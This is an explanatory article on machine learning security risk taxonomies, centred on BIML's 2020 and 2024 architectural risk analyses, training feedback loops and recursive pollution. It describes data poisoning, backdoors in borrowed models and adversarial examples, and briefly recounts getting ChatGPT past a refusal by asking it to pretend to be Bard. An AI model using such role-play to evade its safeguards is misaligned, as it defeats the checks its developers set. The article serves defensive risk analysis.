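# Security risk taxonomies for machine learning and feedback loops from model-generated training data

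## What are a security risk taxonomy and a training feedback loop?

A security risk taxonomy for machine learning classifies the ways a machine learning system can fail or be attacked, for example by the part of the system where the problem starts. A training feedback loop is a path by which a model's output returns, directly or through its effects on the world, to the data that trains that model or a later one. Security engineers include these loops in their taxonomies alongside deliberate sabotage of training data, although a loop can do harm without anyone intending it. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) presents one such taxonomy, a list of 78 risks drawn up at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which McGraw co-founded.

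### A translation service from end to end

McGraw and colleagues divided a generic machine learning system into nine parts and illustrated their scheme by identifying each part in Google's neural translation system. The first part is raw data in the world. Google trained on internal datasets whose origins it did not make entirely clear, though it mentioned Wikipedia and news sites. Engineers then assemble a dataset by pairing each sentence with its translation and cutting the words into smaller fragments. They divide the pairs into a training set, from which the system learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its performance.

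A learning algorithm then uses the training set to adjust a neural network's parameters, which are its numerical settings, so that the network's output comes closer to the translations in the data. Evaluation runs alongside training and uses BLEU, a standard score for the quality of machine-translated text. The trained network, with its millions of learned parameters, is the model. Using the model is called inference. When somebody types a sentence into Google Translate, the inference algorithm runs it through the model and produces a sentence in the target language. This output is the ninth and last part of the diagram, but it may later appear in an email, a product page or an encyclopedia article.

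A machine learning system is offline if its makers train it, freeze it and then run the frozen version. An online system keeps learning while people use it, so its inputs also become training data. McGraw and colleagues saw some security advantage in the offline design, because an online system stays exposed to bad data for longer. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from raw Twitter content and turned racist and sexist, and that Microsoft soon had to withdraw. The distinction blurs when a company replaces one offline model with another. It may freeze its translation model and still train a successor next year on fresh web text, which includes translations produced by earlier models. Each model is offline, but the series keeps learning, partly from its own output.

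### Risk, threat, attack and control

Security engineers try to distinguish between risks, threats, attacks, and controls, though not always consistently. In a design review, a risk is a way the design can fail, whether or not anybody attacks it. A threat is somebody who might do harm. In *Architectural Risk Analysis*, a chapter of his book on software security, McGraw (2006) reserved the word "threat" for actors such as fraudsters and criticized Microsoft for using it to mean risk. An attack is a deliberate act that exploits one or more risks. A control, or countermeasure, prevents a risk from occurring or at least detects it when it does.

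The translation service's training text comes from pages that strangers can edit, which is a risk. Someone who wants the service to translate a rival's brand name as an insult is a threat. Publishing a few thousand pages with that false translation, for the crawler (the program that collects web text) to pick up, is an attack. This kind of attack is called data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns. Checking where sentence pairs came from before adding them to the dataset would be a control.

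Some analysts attach numbers. McGraw's 2006 chapter treats risk as probability times impact, and it works through a classic version of the sum, the annualized loss expectancy:

ALE = SLE × ARO

Here SLE is the loss from a single event and ARO is the number of such events expected in a year. In McGraw's example, an online share-trading system lets through unauthorized trades that cost $150 each to reverse. At 100 such trades a year, the expected loss is $15,000, which a trading company might well decide to accept. McGraw considered the figure only a rough guide and preferred rating risks as high, medium or low to what he called pretend precision. An annual rate seems hard to estimate for a translation model that trains on its own mistranslations, and the BIML team picked its ten leading risks by judgement.

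A taxonomy classifies such risks. Weber, Karger and Paradkar, in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, defined the word as "an ordered system that indicates natural relationships". They wanted one because, before building security tools, they needed to know what kinds of flaw existed and which mattered. The older classifications were either out of date or sorted flaws by features that didn't help them.

The first benefit of a good taxonomy is a more complete list of risks. An analyst who goes through a system part by part has to consider even the parts where nobody has yet reported an attack. How complete the list is still depends on how the analyst divides the system. A risk that arises between two parts can be missed, so McGraw and colleagues added a group of system-wide risks.

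A taxonomy also gives people common names for flaws, which they need to compare tools or findings. In November 2005 NIST, the US standards agency, held the workshop recorded in *Software Security Assurance Tools, Techniques, and Metrics*, partly to refine a taxonomy of flaws and partly to agree on which functions of security tools should get specifications and standard tests first. Agreement on terms comes slowly. Thirteen years after McGraw's complaint about Microsoft, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019) noted that people sometimes call an architectural risk analysis a threat model, which is more or less the usage he had objected to.

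A taxonomy by component also helps an engineer decide where to put a control. A bad translation shows up in the output, but if the model produced it because it trained on old machine translations, filtering the output doesn't fix the cause. A better place for the control is where raw text comes in. BIML lists its advice on loops under raw data, and recommends looking for loops in the data streams and avoiding them.

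### Why reviewers turned from attacks to designs

Architectural risk analysis is a review of a system's design, component by component, that lists and ranks what could go wrong before anyone builds or changes the system. It came out of software security, partly from frustration with a practice known as "penetrate and patch". According to McGraw and colleagues, hackers in the 1990s found holes in everyday software, the press reported them, and vendors patched them one at a time. This fixed individual faults but did not address why the software had so many.

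Software security faults are either bugs, which are mistakes in the code, or flaws, which are mistakes in the design. A flaw can remain even when the code does exactly what the programmer intended. A common example of a bug is a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The article *Software Security* gives inconsistent error handling as an example of a flaw. McGraw estimated that design flaws account for about half of all security problems, though this round figure seems to be a rule of thumb.

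The voting machines he discusses illustrate the difference. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and his students examined a Diebold terminal that took a smart card from each voter, checked that the card was active, collected the vote, and then instructed the card to mark itself as cancelled. A voter with a home-made card programmed to ignore that instruction could vote any number of times. The later count could not have identified the extra votes, because the terminal stored a voter's serial number only when the voter decided not to vote. Each of these steps could run exactly as written and the terminal would still be insecure, because its design kept the record of a used vote on a card the voter carried.

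Testing sometimes finds such problems. A penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a finished system, works quite well on networks, where everyone roughly knows what a correct configuration looks like. In the magazine column *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, McGraw (2006) argued that it works much less well on software written for a new purpose. A program that fails a set of ready-made attacks is certainly in a bad state, but if it passes, its owner learns only that it withstood those attacks. McGraw called such tests badness-ometers because their scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows", with no reading for "secure".

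Lists of attacks have the same limit when analysts apply them to a design on paper. The best-known list is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In 1998 McGraw and two colleagues used a similar procedure to review early Java Card systems, which are software for smart cards. Each analyst worked through the known attacks alone, and when they met, none of them had found a standard attack that obviously applied. They were unwilling to tell their client, Visa, that the system was secure on that basis, so they described to one another how it worked. They found that they disagreed, and that the security problems lay in the points of disagreement.

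McGraw turned this into a method. The analysts first draw the whole system on one page. They then check the drawing against known attacks, look for places where competent people understand the design differently, and examine the outside software it depends on. McGraw acknowledged that most such reviews were ad hoc, that the results depended heavily on who did them, and that two teams' findings were hard to compare. Writing for InformIT, he also conceded that every available approach takes a lot of labour. These problems remain, and they apply to machine learning too, where few people know both that field and security. BIML's generic diagram is meant to give each team a starting point for its one-page drawing. The group thought that machine learning in 2020 was repeating the software security of the 1990s, with the press reporting one spectacular attack after another and little attention paid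 to design.

### How output gets back into training

BIML's 2020 analysis calls the risk of a feedback loop "looping" and also uses translation as its example. Google Translate reportedly once trained on web pages that it had itself produced. It is unclear whether this happened, because McGraw and colleagues call it a rumour when they describe the risk but state it as fact one page later, in their advice on controls. Even if the story is false, a service that publishes its output where it also collects its data can end up collecting that output, and its owners may not notice.

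The public web is the first of three routes. Website owners run their pages through a translation service, a crawler gathers the pages, and the next model is trained on them as examples of how people write. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that text existing in many parallel translations makes up a large share of web content in languages with little material online. They inferred from its low quality that machines had probably produced it, but this finding does not show damage to any model. Machine-translated text can also enter through Wikipedia, one of the sources that Google named. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, Wikimedia has run a machine translation tool since July 2023, and it covers more than 70 languages that other services do not support. In small languages, model output can return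 to training data in few steps. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr's first act after taking over the Greenlandic Wikipedia was to delete nearly all of it.

A system's own logs provide a second route for model output to enter training data, without leaving the company. Suppose the translation service stores each request with the sentence it returned. Two years later, another team needs sentence pairs and finds millions in those logs. Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe this problem from experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They call such a team an undeclared consumer because it uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. They mainly recommend restricting access, because engineers under deadline pressure take whatever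 data is closest to hand.

The third route is deliberate: a developer who has too few real sentence pairs for, say, Yoruba can have a model generate more. Live in the Future reports, at second hand, that researchers in Helsinki used such data, though noisy, to improve translation for poorly served languages in 2025. A team that does this knows which of its data a model made, so it can count, check or exclude that data. Text from the web has no such label, and a log may have lost its label by the time anyone reuses it. All three routes can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety over successive rounds of training, but a developer has much more control over the third.

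Sculley and colleagues also drew a distinction between feedback loops that does not depend on the route. They counted feedback loops as a form of technical debt, the extra work that building software quickly creates later, because a loop makes a model's behaviour hard to predict before release. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. An online shop's ranking model may train only on real customers' clicks, but customers can click only on products the model showed them. The textbook solution is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes chooses options it knows little about to learn how they would perform. Sculley and colleagues warned that these methods do not necessarily scale to the number of options in a real product. They suggested adding some randomness to what the system shows, or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence.

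In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, and a change to either alters what people click on in both. The systems can have different owners. Two investment firms' market models can react to each other's trades, and a bug in one then affects the other. Two translation companies that crawl the same web are in a similar position. The Google Translate case fits neither definition neatly, because it involves a single system whose output travels through the world and comes back. All these loops are harder to detect when they work slowly, as they do when a company rarely updates its models.

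### With and without an adversary

Poisoning and looping can both leave a wrong sentence pair in a training set, and the next model will learn from it. Poisoning requires an adversary with a purpose and access to some of the data, while a loop requires only a design that lets model output back into the training data. McGraw and colleagues make the same distinction among their ten leading risks, attributing some to an attacker's intentions and others to flaws that well-meaning engineers built in, though they add that attackers can also target those flaws.

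It is debatable whether a feedback loop is a security issue. It hardly qualifies under the vocabulary of 2006, because it involves no threat, and McGraw wrote then that vulnerabilities "would not matter if nobody were hell-bent on exploiting them". By 2020 he and his co-authors had taken a broader view, arguing that an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure. The broader view seems more useful for machine learning, where a system's behavior depends so heavily on its data, but it changes the questions an engineer has to ask. BIML advises engineers defending against poisoning to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. The corresponding fraction for a loop is the share written by models, which can grow simply because a translation service is popular.

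## How does an architectural risk analysis sort the risks of a machine learning system?

An architectural risk analysis sorts risks by the part of the design where they arise. In BIML's January 2020 analysis, McGraw and colleagues looked for what could go wrong in each of the nine components of their generic system and labeled each risk with its component, a number and a short name. For instance, a feedback loop in the raw data is labeled `raw:8:looping`. They said they did the work mostly to organize their own thinking, and that every real design should have its own analysis.

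Four of the components are processes: dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation and the inference algorithm. The other five are things or collections of things, such as the raw data and the finished model. Because both kinds count as components, an analyst has to check whether the translation service's text was sound when it arrived and whether the engineers damaged it while preparing it.

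### From raw data to outputs

Raw data in the world has 13 risks, the most of any component, and many of them involve no attacker. One concerns metadata, such as the technical details that a camera saves with each photo. A team might give an image classifier these details to try to improve it. If the dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photos and the cat pictures are mostly Facebook memes, the model will probably learn to tell stock photos from memes. It may score well on similar pictures but mislabel a high-resolution photo of a cat.

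Dataset assembly has eight risks. Engineers do much of their cleaning, cutting and labelling at this stage, and each step can destroy information. McGraw and colleagues mention Spanish text that loses its accents when software converts it to ASCII, an old character set for English. *Año* ("year") becomes *ano* ("anus"), and a translation model learns from the corrupted text.

The datasets component covers the training, validation and test sets and has seven risks. Engineers use the validation set to adjust the learning process. Many teams use a small dataset of their own to adapt a model that somebody else trained. That model may contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The backdoor may remain in the product the team releases.

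McGraw and colleagues consider the learning algorithm far less dangerous than the data, yet they list 11 risks for it, the second-highest number of any component. Several come from careless scientific practice. Training the same network on a different graphics chip, even a supposedly identical one, can produce very different results, and researchers often leave out details others need to repeat their work. A team that can't reproduce its own model will also struggle to tell tampering from ordinary variation.

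The analysis lists seven risks for evaluation. The best known is overfitting, in which a powerful model practically memorizes its training data and does badly on new data. This is also a security problem, because an attacker can fool such a model with an input that differs only slightly from a training example.

The last four components concern the finished system in use. The five input risks begin with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. The model also has five risks, including theft, since someone who observes enough inputs and outputs can build a copy. The inference algorithm has six, including a tradeoff over confidence scores. Reporting these scores helps an attacker see which changes to an input are working, but without them users can't tell when to distrust an answer. Outputs have seven risks.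 For example, an attacker who gets between the system and its users can change the answers, and the users may not notice because nobody understands very well why the model answers as it does.

Ten further risks arise between components or from the system as a whole. For example, an image classifier's guess may go into a database where another program treats it as a fact, and testing the classifier alone would not measure the harm. Another risk is that a model that looks for intruders on a network raises so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention to it.

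These entries add up to 79, 69 for the components and ten for the system, but McGraw and colleagues give the total as 78. The difference is probably due to a numbering slip. The number `inference:3` appears twice, once for hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose and training does not change) and once for confidence scores. In slides for a February 2021 talk, McGraw counted five risks for the inference algorithm, which gave him a total of 78. His tally includes the system-wide risks, although the abstract of the team's magazine article, *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020), ties all 78 to the nine components.

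Of the 79 entries, 28 fall under the first three components, which all concern data before training. Adding the input risks brings the share to about 42 percent. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw put the share of security risk that comes from data at "60% or more", but he didn't show how he reached that figure. Counting entries can't confirm or refute it, because the count doesn't reflect how serious each risk is.

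### Six attacks and three attack surfaces

McGraw and colleagues do not list attacks as risks, because one attack can exploit several risks at once. Someone trying to plant false translations might rely on web pages that anyone can edit, on knowledge of how the engineers filter text, and on a test set too small to reveal the change. Removing one of these weaknesses might stop the attack.

For attacks the group therefore uses a separate taxonomy, which BIML had already published in May 2019. An attacker either manipulates the system's behaviour or extracts information, and the target is the training data, the input or the model. This gives six combinations:

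| | Training data | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Publishing bogus figures that a financial forecasting model will learn from | Altering a stop sign so that a model reads it as a speed limit | Releasing a free model with a hidden backdoor for others to adopt |
| **Extraction** | Querying a model to learn details of the records in its training data | Inferring facts in a patient's medical record from the drug dose a model recommends | Copying a model's behaviour or parameters |

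Manipulating an input misleads the model about that one input, whereas manipulating training data changes how the model treats later inputs. In an online system, a single message can do both. NIST had published a broader draft taxonomy in October 2019, and McGraw and colleagues argued that theirs was simpler and more useful to people with a system to secure.

McGraw and colleagues also divide the system into three attack surfaces, meaning the places where an attacker can try to feed something in, interfere with the processing or get data out. Deployment is the running model and its software, which an attacker can often study at length from outside. Engineering is the process that builds the model, and sensitive data may be most exposed there. Data sources are furthest from the model's behaviour, but an attacker may find them the easiest to change without anyone noticing. McGraw and colleagues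 compare this to robbers preferring a convenience store to a bank, because the store has weaker protection even though it holds less money. An attacker may choose a public data source for the same reason.

A feedback loop that arises by accident has no place in the table of attacks and appears only in the list of risks.

### Where poisoning appears

The main entry for poisoning, `data:1:poisoning`, is under datasets, but McGraw and colleagues note that an attacker can manipulate any of the first three components, or all of them in a coordinated way. They spread related entries over most of the list. For example, the attacker who wants the translation service to insult a rival's brand could start with the raw data, where BIML lists untrustworthy sources as the second risk (`raw:2:trustworthiness`).

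An attacker could also interfere while the dataset is being assembled. He could bribe or impersonate the people who annotate the data, or learn the filtering rules and write pages that pass them. He might even influence how the engineers divide the data into training and test sets, which McGraw and colleagues compare to practising "mind control" on the system. In this way he could raise the error rate for a single category or set up a trigger for a backdoor. Under datasets, McGraw and colleagues also list a malicious supervisor, who supplies wrong answers for the model to learn. In their example, the supervisor has every tank in a satellite photo counted as two.

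If the service learns online, an attacker can gradually shift its behaviour by feeding it misleading material through ordinary use, without touching a stored dataset. BIML lists this risk under datasets, the learning algorithm and the inference algorithm. It puts malicious employees under system-wide risks and remarks that poisoning would suit them well because it is so hard to spot.

Listing poisoning risks under separate components of the design helps because different people can act on different components. Access controls might stop a malicious employee, though McGraw and colleagues concede that such controls are not really feasible for public data. Operators of an online system can periodically reset it to a known state, which leaves an attacker less time to work on it. But no entry considers these risks in combination, so a team that reviews the components in order could judge each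 risk tolerable and never consider an attacker who exploits four of them.

The analysis also has far fewer controls than risks. Only 18 of the 79 entries have a control of their own, and the main poisoning entry does not. The controls under datasets concern how similar the training, validation and test sets should be. For poisoning, an engineer has to rely on general advice, such as protecting data sources "if you can", checking for outliers and keeping datasets under version control so that changes are recorded. In Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, McGraw said that the work was more about identifying risks than about what to do, and that identifying them was "more than half the battle". This seems optimistic for poisoning, because an engineer who understands the risk can still be unable to tell the bad sentence pairs from the good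 ones.

### Where the feedback loop appears

Three entries cover feedback loops, and they differ slightly. `raw:8:looping`, under raw data, describes a model "confounded by subtle feedback loops" when its output comes back to it, with the example of Google Translate training on its own translations. `input:4:looped input`, under inputs, covers output that goes out into the world and returns as input to the running system. McGraw and colleagues add that this output sometimes gets into the training data as well. `output:7:looped output`, under outputs, mostly repeats the inputs entry.

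Output that returns as input has quite different effects from output that returns as training data. Suppose a hotel translates its Turkish website into English with the translation service, and a visitor then uses the same service to translate the English page into Japanese. The Japanese version inherits the mistakes of the English one, but the model hasn't changed, and a visitor who starts from the Turkish page avoids them. If a crawler collects the English page as training text, the next model may learn the mistakes and repeat them to everybody. BIML's wording doesn't distinguish these cases. They can be the same event in an online system, but most systems in use at the time were offline, as McGraw and colleagues say of classifiers in particular.

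Feedback loops are hard to place in any scheme that sorts risks by component, because a loop is a connection between components. A reviewer of a translation service can miss the loop by looking only at the raw data, which contains plausible sentence pairs, or only at the outputs, which go to customers as intended. Listing the loop under both components at least gives the reviewer of each a reason to ask about the other. The system-wide section would have suited loops better, but it has no entry for them. Its closest entry, on error propagation, covers a model's mistakes spreading into a larger decision process but not their return to the model.

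Only the raw data entry includes a control: "Look for loops in data streams and avoid them." McGraw and colleagues don't explain how to look for loops, or what an engineer should do if avoiding them would mean giving up the public web as a source. A company can check its own logs and published pages, but it can't easily find out what its customers did with their translations. The general advice about outliers probably won't help much, because a fluent machine translation doesn't look like an outlier.

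### Ranking without probabilities

BIML's top ten risks rank adversarial examples first and poisoning second. The other eight are online system manipulation, attacks through a borrowed model, data confidentiality, data trustworthiness, reproducibility, overfitting, encoding integrity (damage to data during preparation) and output integrity. Looping is not on the list, but four years later BIML put a closely related risk first in its list for large language models.

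McGraw and colleagues give no probability or expected loss for any risk. They write that they ranked the risks within each component and then considered the system as a whole, and the risk labels give some idea of how this worked. The top ten cites 16 entries from the long list, 13 of them numbered 1 or 2 in their component. The 16 include every component's number 1 but no system-wide risk. Looping is eighth of 13 under raw data, fourth of five under inputs and last of seven under outputs, so it had little chance of being selected when most entries came from the top of each list.

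The division into components can't be the whole explanation, because online manipulation also has entries in three components, and the team combined those and ranked the result third. The team may have thought loops were a minor problem, which would have been reasonable in early 2020, when the web contained much less model-generated text. It didn't state its reasons for the order, so a reader can't tell whether this was one of them.

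The ranking is incomplete by McGraw's own earlier standard. His 2006 chapter says that a superior risk analysis ties concerns about a system to measures of probability and impact that matter to the organization building it. The procedure he described for InformIT likewise includes estimating how likely an attack is to succeed and how it would affect the business. A generic system has no business behind it. The same flaw can mistranslate a menu or a drug label, and only the team that runs the service knows which is likely. *Risk Analysis in Software Design* (Verdon and McGraw, 2004) similarly treats risk analysis as a tool for business decisions. A team that adopts BIML's list therefore has to rate the risks again for its own case, and looping might well move up if the team publishes its output where it also collects its data.

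Scoring the risks would not necessarily have made the ranking more reliable. Some analysts have used DREAD, a method that scores threats from 1 to 10 in categories such as damage potential and the number of affected users. Mauri and Damiani report in *STRIDE-AI* that it can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective. BIML's ranking is subjective too, and its top choice is particularly hard to understand, because McGraw and colleagues put adversarial examples first while complaining that these have received so much attention that people forget the other risks.

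### Shostack's review and Microsoft's approach

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed BIML's analysis soon after it appeared. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he welcomed it as an important step but found parts of the list hard to use. He couldn't tell which issues belonged under data confidentiality and which under data storage, since insecure storage is itself a threat to confidentiality. He also thought the list mixed things an attacker could do, things that could go wrong, and legal risks that were more like consequences. Some of the names puzzled him too, such as "trustworthiness" for the entry about tampering with input data.

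Shostack thought BIML could have reduced the overlap by also analysing data flows, the movements of data between components, though this would have added repetition. The repetition might have been worthwhile for feedback loops, because an analyst who follows each flow to its end, including flows that leave the company, has to ask where a published translation goes next. BIML's diagram shows information flows as arrows, but BIML assigns its risks to the boxes and ovals.

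Shostack did not think these problems were fatal, and suggested testing how well the document worked for its three intended audiences: machine learning engineers, security practitioners, and people who already work on machine learning security. He expected it to work best for the last group. His main conclusion was that the document is more useful as an analysis than as an analytic tool. Microsoft's STRIDE gives analysts six words to prompt their thinking in a meeting. The 78 risks are more like a library, and he wanted to know when a team should consult it and who should take part.

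A month earlier he had reviewed Microsoft's own guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which sorts risks by attack instead of by component. Its entry for targeted data poisoning includes a description, an example, possible countermeasures, the nearest equivalent in ordinary computer security and a severity rating of "critical". In the example, an attacker submits a legitimate antivirus program as malware so that a detection model learns to block it. Indiscriminate poisoning, which spoils a dataset without aiming at a particular result, has the lower rating of "important".

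Marshall and colleagues call poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there are no standard ways to detect it and many systems depend on unchecked public data. Their advice is more specific than BIML's, and so more useful to an engineer who mainly wants to know what to do about poisoning. They recommend monitoring the distribution of the training data daily, with alerts when it changes, and they cite a defence called Reject on Negative Impact, which discards training samples that make the model worse. They also tell reviewers to assume that someone has already compromised both the data and its supplier.

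Shostack's criticism of the Microsoft documents partly explains the appeal of BIML's approach (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Threat Modeling Thursday*, 2020). In one of Microsoft's scenarios, an attacker without special privileges could change a diagnosis by adding noise to an X-ray image. Shostack sketched how such a system would work and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back into the hospital's image store. A diagram would have exposed this assumption, and BIML's analysis starts with a diagram. Shostack also worried that Microsoft's long lists of review questions would encourage teams to leave security until just before release. A later Microsoft post, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, describes threat modelling as a way to find and prioritize risks early.

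Starting from a diagram can still produce a long list. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* models an image classifier, Husky AI, in Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which proposed 96 threats. It reports that engineers commonly complain that the tool produces too much noise and that the results take too long to review. BIML's list is shorter, with 78 risks chosen by people rather than software.

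The groups also differ in what they count as a security problem, and this difference matters more for feedback loops. Microsoft's researchers studied accidental failures as well as attacks, but the companion guide that engineers use to decide which machine learning problems need an urgent fix covers only intentional, malicious behaviour (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). A translation service that got worse because it had trained on its own output would have no severity rating in that guide, even if it misled many customers.

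## Why does the 2024 analysis of language models rank recursive pollution first?

Recursive pollution, a failure that needs no attacker, comes first among the ten risks that worried BIML most in its second analysis, according to Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*. BIML published the analysis, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, on 24 January 2024, partly to show how a team could adapt the original 78 risks to a particular kind of system. McGraw and Figueroa wrote it with Richie Bonett and Katie McMahon. It lists 81 risks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

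Recursive pollution occurs when a model's wrong output enters later training data and the next model repeats or amplifies the mistakes. The 2020 label, looping, is broader and covers any output that returns to the model, even a correct machine translation collected by a crawler.

### Four components in a black box

The 2020 analysis suited a team that built its whole system. By 2024 most companies that wanted a language model rented a foundation model from a vendor such as OpenAI or Google. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that customers adapt to their own needs. In Decipher's *Q&A*, McGraw said that when his group redrew its nine-part diagram for language models, four of the parts were inside a black box. The vendor had already chosen the training set, divided it up and decided when training was finished, and customers usually didn't know what those decisions were.

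BIML assigned 23 of the 81 risks to this black box. The other risks belong to particular components or to the system as a whole, according to the summary quoted in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024). A company that builds a translation service on a rented model, for example, can check its own glossary and its customers' sentence pairs, but it can't find out whether the vendor's web scrape included ten years of bad machine translations.

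In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, McGraw said that training a model further on a company's own material leaves the built-in risks in place and hides them "even further". He added that open models have the same risks as closed ones. A company that downloads a model's parameters can run it privately and modify it, but the parameters don't show which web pages the model was trained on.

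The way vendors train these models also explains how errors get into them. McGraw described three stages in an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. People then fine-tune it with examples of the answers they want. Finally, the vendor writes prompts that steer the model's behaviour without deeply changing the network. Nobody marks anything right or wrong in the first stage, so the model learns a common mistake the same way it learns a common fact.

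### The new top ten

BIML considered recursive pollution and data debt the two biggest risks, according to its press release for the analysis, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024). A developer takes on data debt by training on a huge collection that contains poison, garbage, nonsense and noise, much of it difficult or impossible to remove. Data debt resembles the technical debt that Sculley and colleagues described. This bad data can come from people as well as models, so even the first language model trained on the web had data debt. Recursive pollution adds to the debt each time a developer scrapes the web again.

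McGraw was inconsistent about how large the debt is. In the press release, he describes data oceans "full of" bad material, but he told Decipher there was "not much of it" in the scrapes. Both statements could be true if they refer to different collections. The difference matters because a small amount of scattered nonsense might have little effect on a model.

Five more of the leading risks came up in the interview with Farrow:

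- Improper use means giving a language model a job that is not really word prediction. Their example was medicine.
- Prompt manipulation means wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions. McGraw got ChatGPT to do something it had refused to do by asking it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot.
- Poison in the data includes the material that vendors took in from sites such as 4chan, a message board known for abuse.
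- Data ownership concerns the authors and companies suing vendors over the use of their work, some of which researchers have managed to extract from finished models almost unchanged.
- Encoding integrity was already in the 2020 top ten. In a language model it also covers the internal representation that the model builds for itself, which people find hard to interpret.

Adversarial examples and poisoning were the top two risks in 2020. In the 2024 analysis, both rank below recursive pollution and data debt, if prompt manipulation counts as the closest successor to adversarial examples.

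### From a confident error to a feedback loop

BIML's argument for the top ranking has several steps, some of which had much better support than others in January 2024. The first is that language models make mistakes in confident, fluent prose, as anyone who had used a chatbot could confirm. That makes the mistakes hard for a reader, and probably a filter, to tell from true statements. McGraw objected to calling these mistakes hallucinations because he thought the word made them sound endearing.

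People then publish the output. Thompson and colleagues' study of machine translation supported this step for an older technology and certain languages. For chatbots, McGraw relied on his impression of the web. He told Farrow that "any scrape after 2021 is pretty suspect" and that many people, himself included, believed pollution was already a problem. ChatGPT only became public in November 2022, so he seems to have chosen the cut-off more as a precaution than on the basis of measurements.

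Later web scrapes collect what people have published, which can include generated text. Vendors had certainly gathered much of the web, but outsiders couldn't tell how much generated text had got in or how much the vendors had filtered out. BIML was worried about this secrecy, and couldn't check this part of its argument because of it.

The collections are also too large for anyone to check. McGraw put the size of a training set at 1.4 trillion items in one interview and 14 trillion in another, and he got some of his figures from contacts because OpenAI had stopped publishing them. Even the smaller set would take one person more than 10,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break, if each item were a word. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) reported that developers typically evaluate their data only superficially because there is so much of it.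 Software can still remove some bad text without anyone reading it, so the claim that much of the debt is impossible to clear was a judgement.

The last step is amplification. McGraw likes to compare it to a guitarist who stands too close to the amplifier. That kind of feedback only builds up if the sound comes back stronger than it went out, and if the guitarist turns the volume down far enough, the note dies away. A simple formula shows the same condition for errors. Let *w* be the share of statements in a generation's training data that are wrong. Suppose the next generation's data inherits *g* times that share and picks up a further share *b* of new errors:

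w(next) = g × w + b

If *g* is below 1, the share of errors levels off at b / (1 − g). If *b*, the share of new errors added each time, is 1 percent, the total settles at 2 percent when *g* is 0.5 and at 10 percent when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the share keeps growing until something else limits it. The value of *g* depends on how much new web text comes from models, how much of that text filters remove and how readily a model repeats its training data. McGraw gave neither Farrow nor Decipher an estimate of any of these. He told Farrow that "the math is bad" and referred him to experiments in which Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on generated data. Later researchers found that the outcome depends heavily on how much real data remains in the training set.

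McGraw also told Decipher about a different kind of damage, in which a model that learns from generated data gradually loses the rare cases in the tails of a bell curve. His example was medicine, where the points that experts argue about tend to lie in the tails. In Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*, Yarin Gal of Oxford University explained that a model produces a limited amount of text, so some rare sentences don't appear in it by chance, and a later model trained only on that text never sees them. A translation model could lose a regional idiom this way even if every sentence it still produced was correct. Evidence that models lose variety therefore doesn't show that false statements multiply, which is what BIML's definition describes.

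A direct test would compare two large models, one trained on polluted data and one on clean data. McGraw told Farrow that hardly anyone could afford this. He estimated that one model cost over $63 million, almost all of it for computing, so vendors had stopped building variants just to see what would happen. The 2024 analysis ranked this risk above the other 80 based on its authors' judgement.

### Who owns the clean data

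Pollution would be less of a problem if every developer could get text written before the chatbots. McGraw thought few could, because large companies had divided the world's data among themselves and no longer shared it, even with one another. He and his colleagues called this data feudalism. *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024) compared it to settlers fencing off a common wilderness. McGraw even claimed that Elon Musk had bought Twitter for its data, but he offered Farrow no evidence.

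A company shut out of these collections can't simply train on a small, clean set of its own. Farrow suggested a model trained only on the law of Virginia, and McGraw replied that every case ever recorded there would amount to a "data puddle", far too little for a language model. He said nobody knew how small a collection could be before the model stopped working well, or what would happen if somebody cleaned a large one. The company must therefore train on the open web as it is or rent a black-box model.

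Restricting access to data may also protect some of it. Farrow pointed out that new material wouldn't get into the original collections, which might prevent the recursion, and McGraw agreed that this "can be good". A vendor with a scrape from 2020 has text that no chatbot wrote. Hoarding data makes customers dependent on a few vendors, but it could also give those vendors a reserve of real data, although with nothing about later events.

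### A list of ingredients

BIML wanted governments to make vendors open up their black-box models. Its analysis suggests how regulators might manage each of the 23 risks, or at least get a look inside the models. McGraw admitted to Farrow that this was an odd position for him. He had in mind something like the ingredients list on a can of food, stating what went into a model and how the vendor fine-tuned it. Customers could then ask why 4chan, for example, was on the list.

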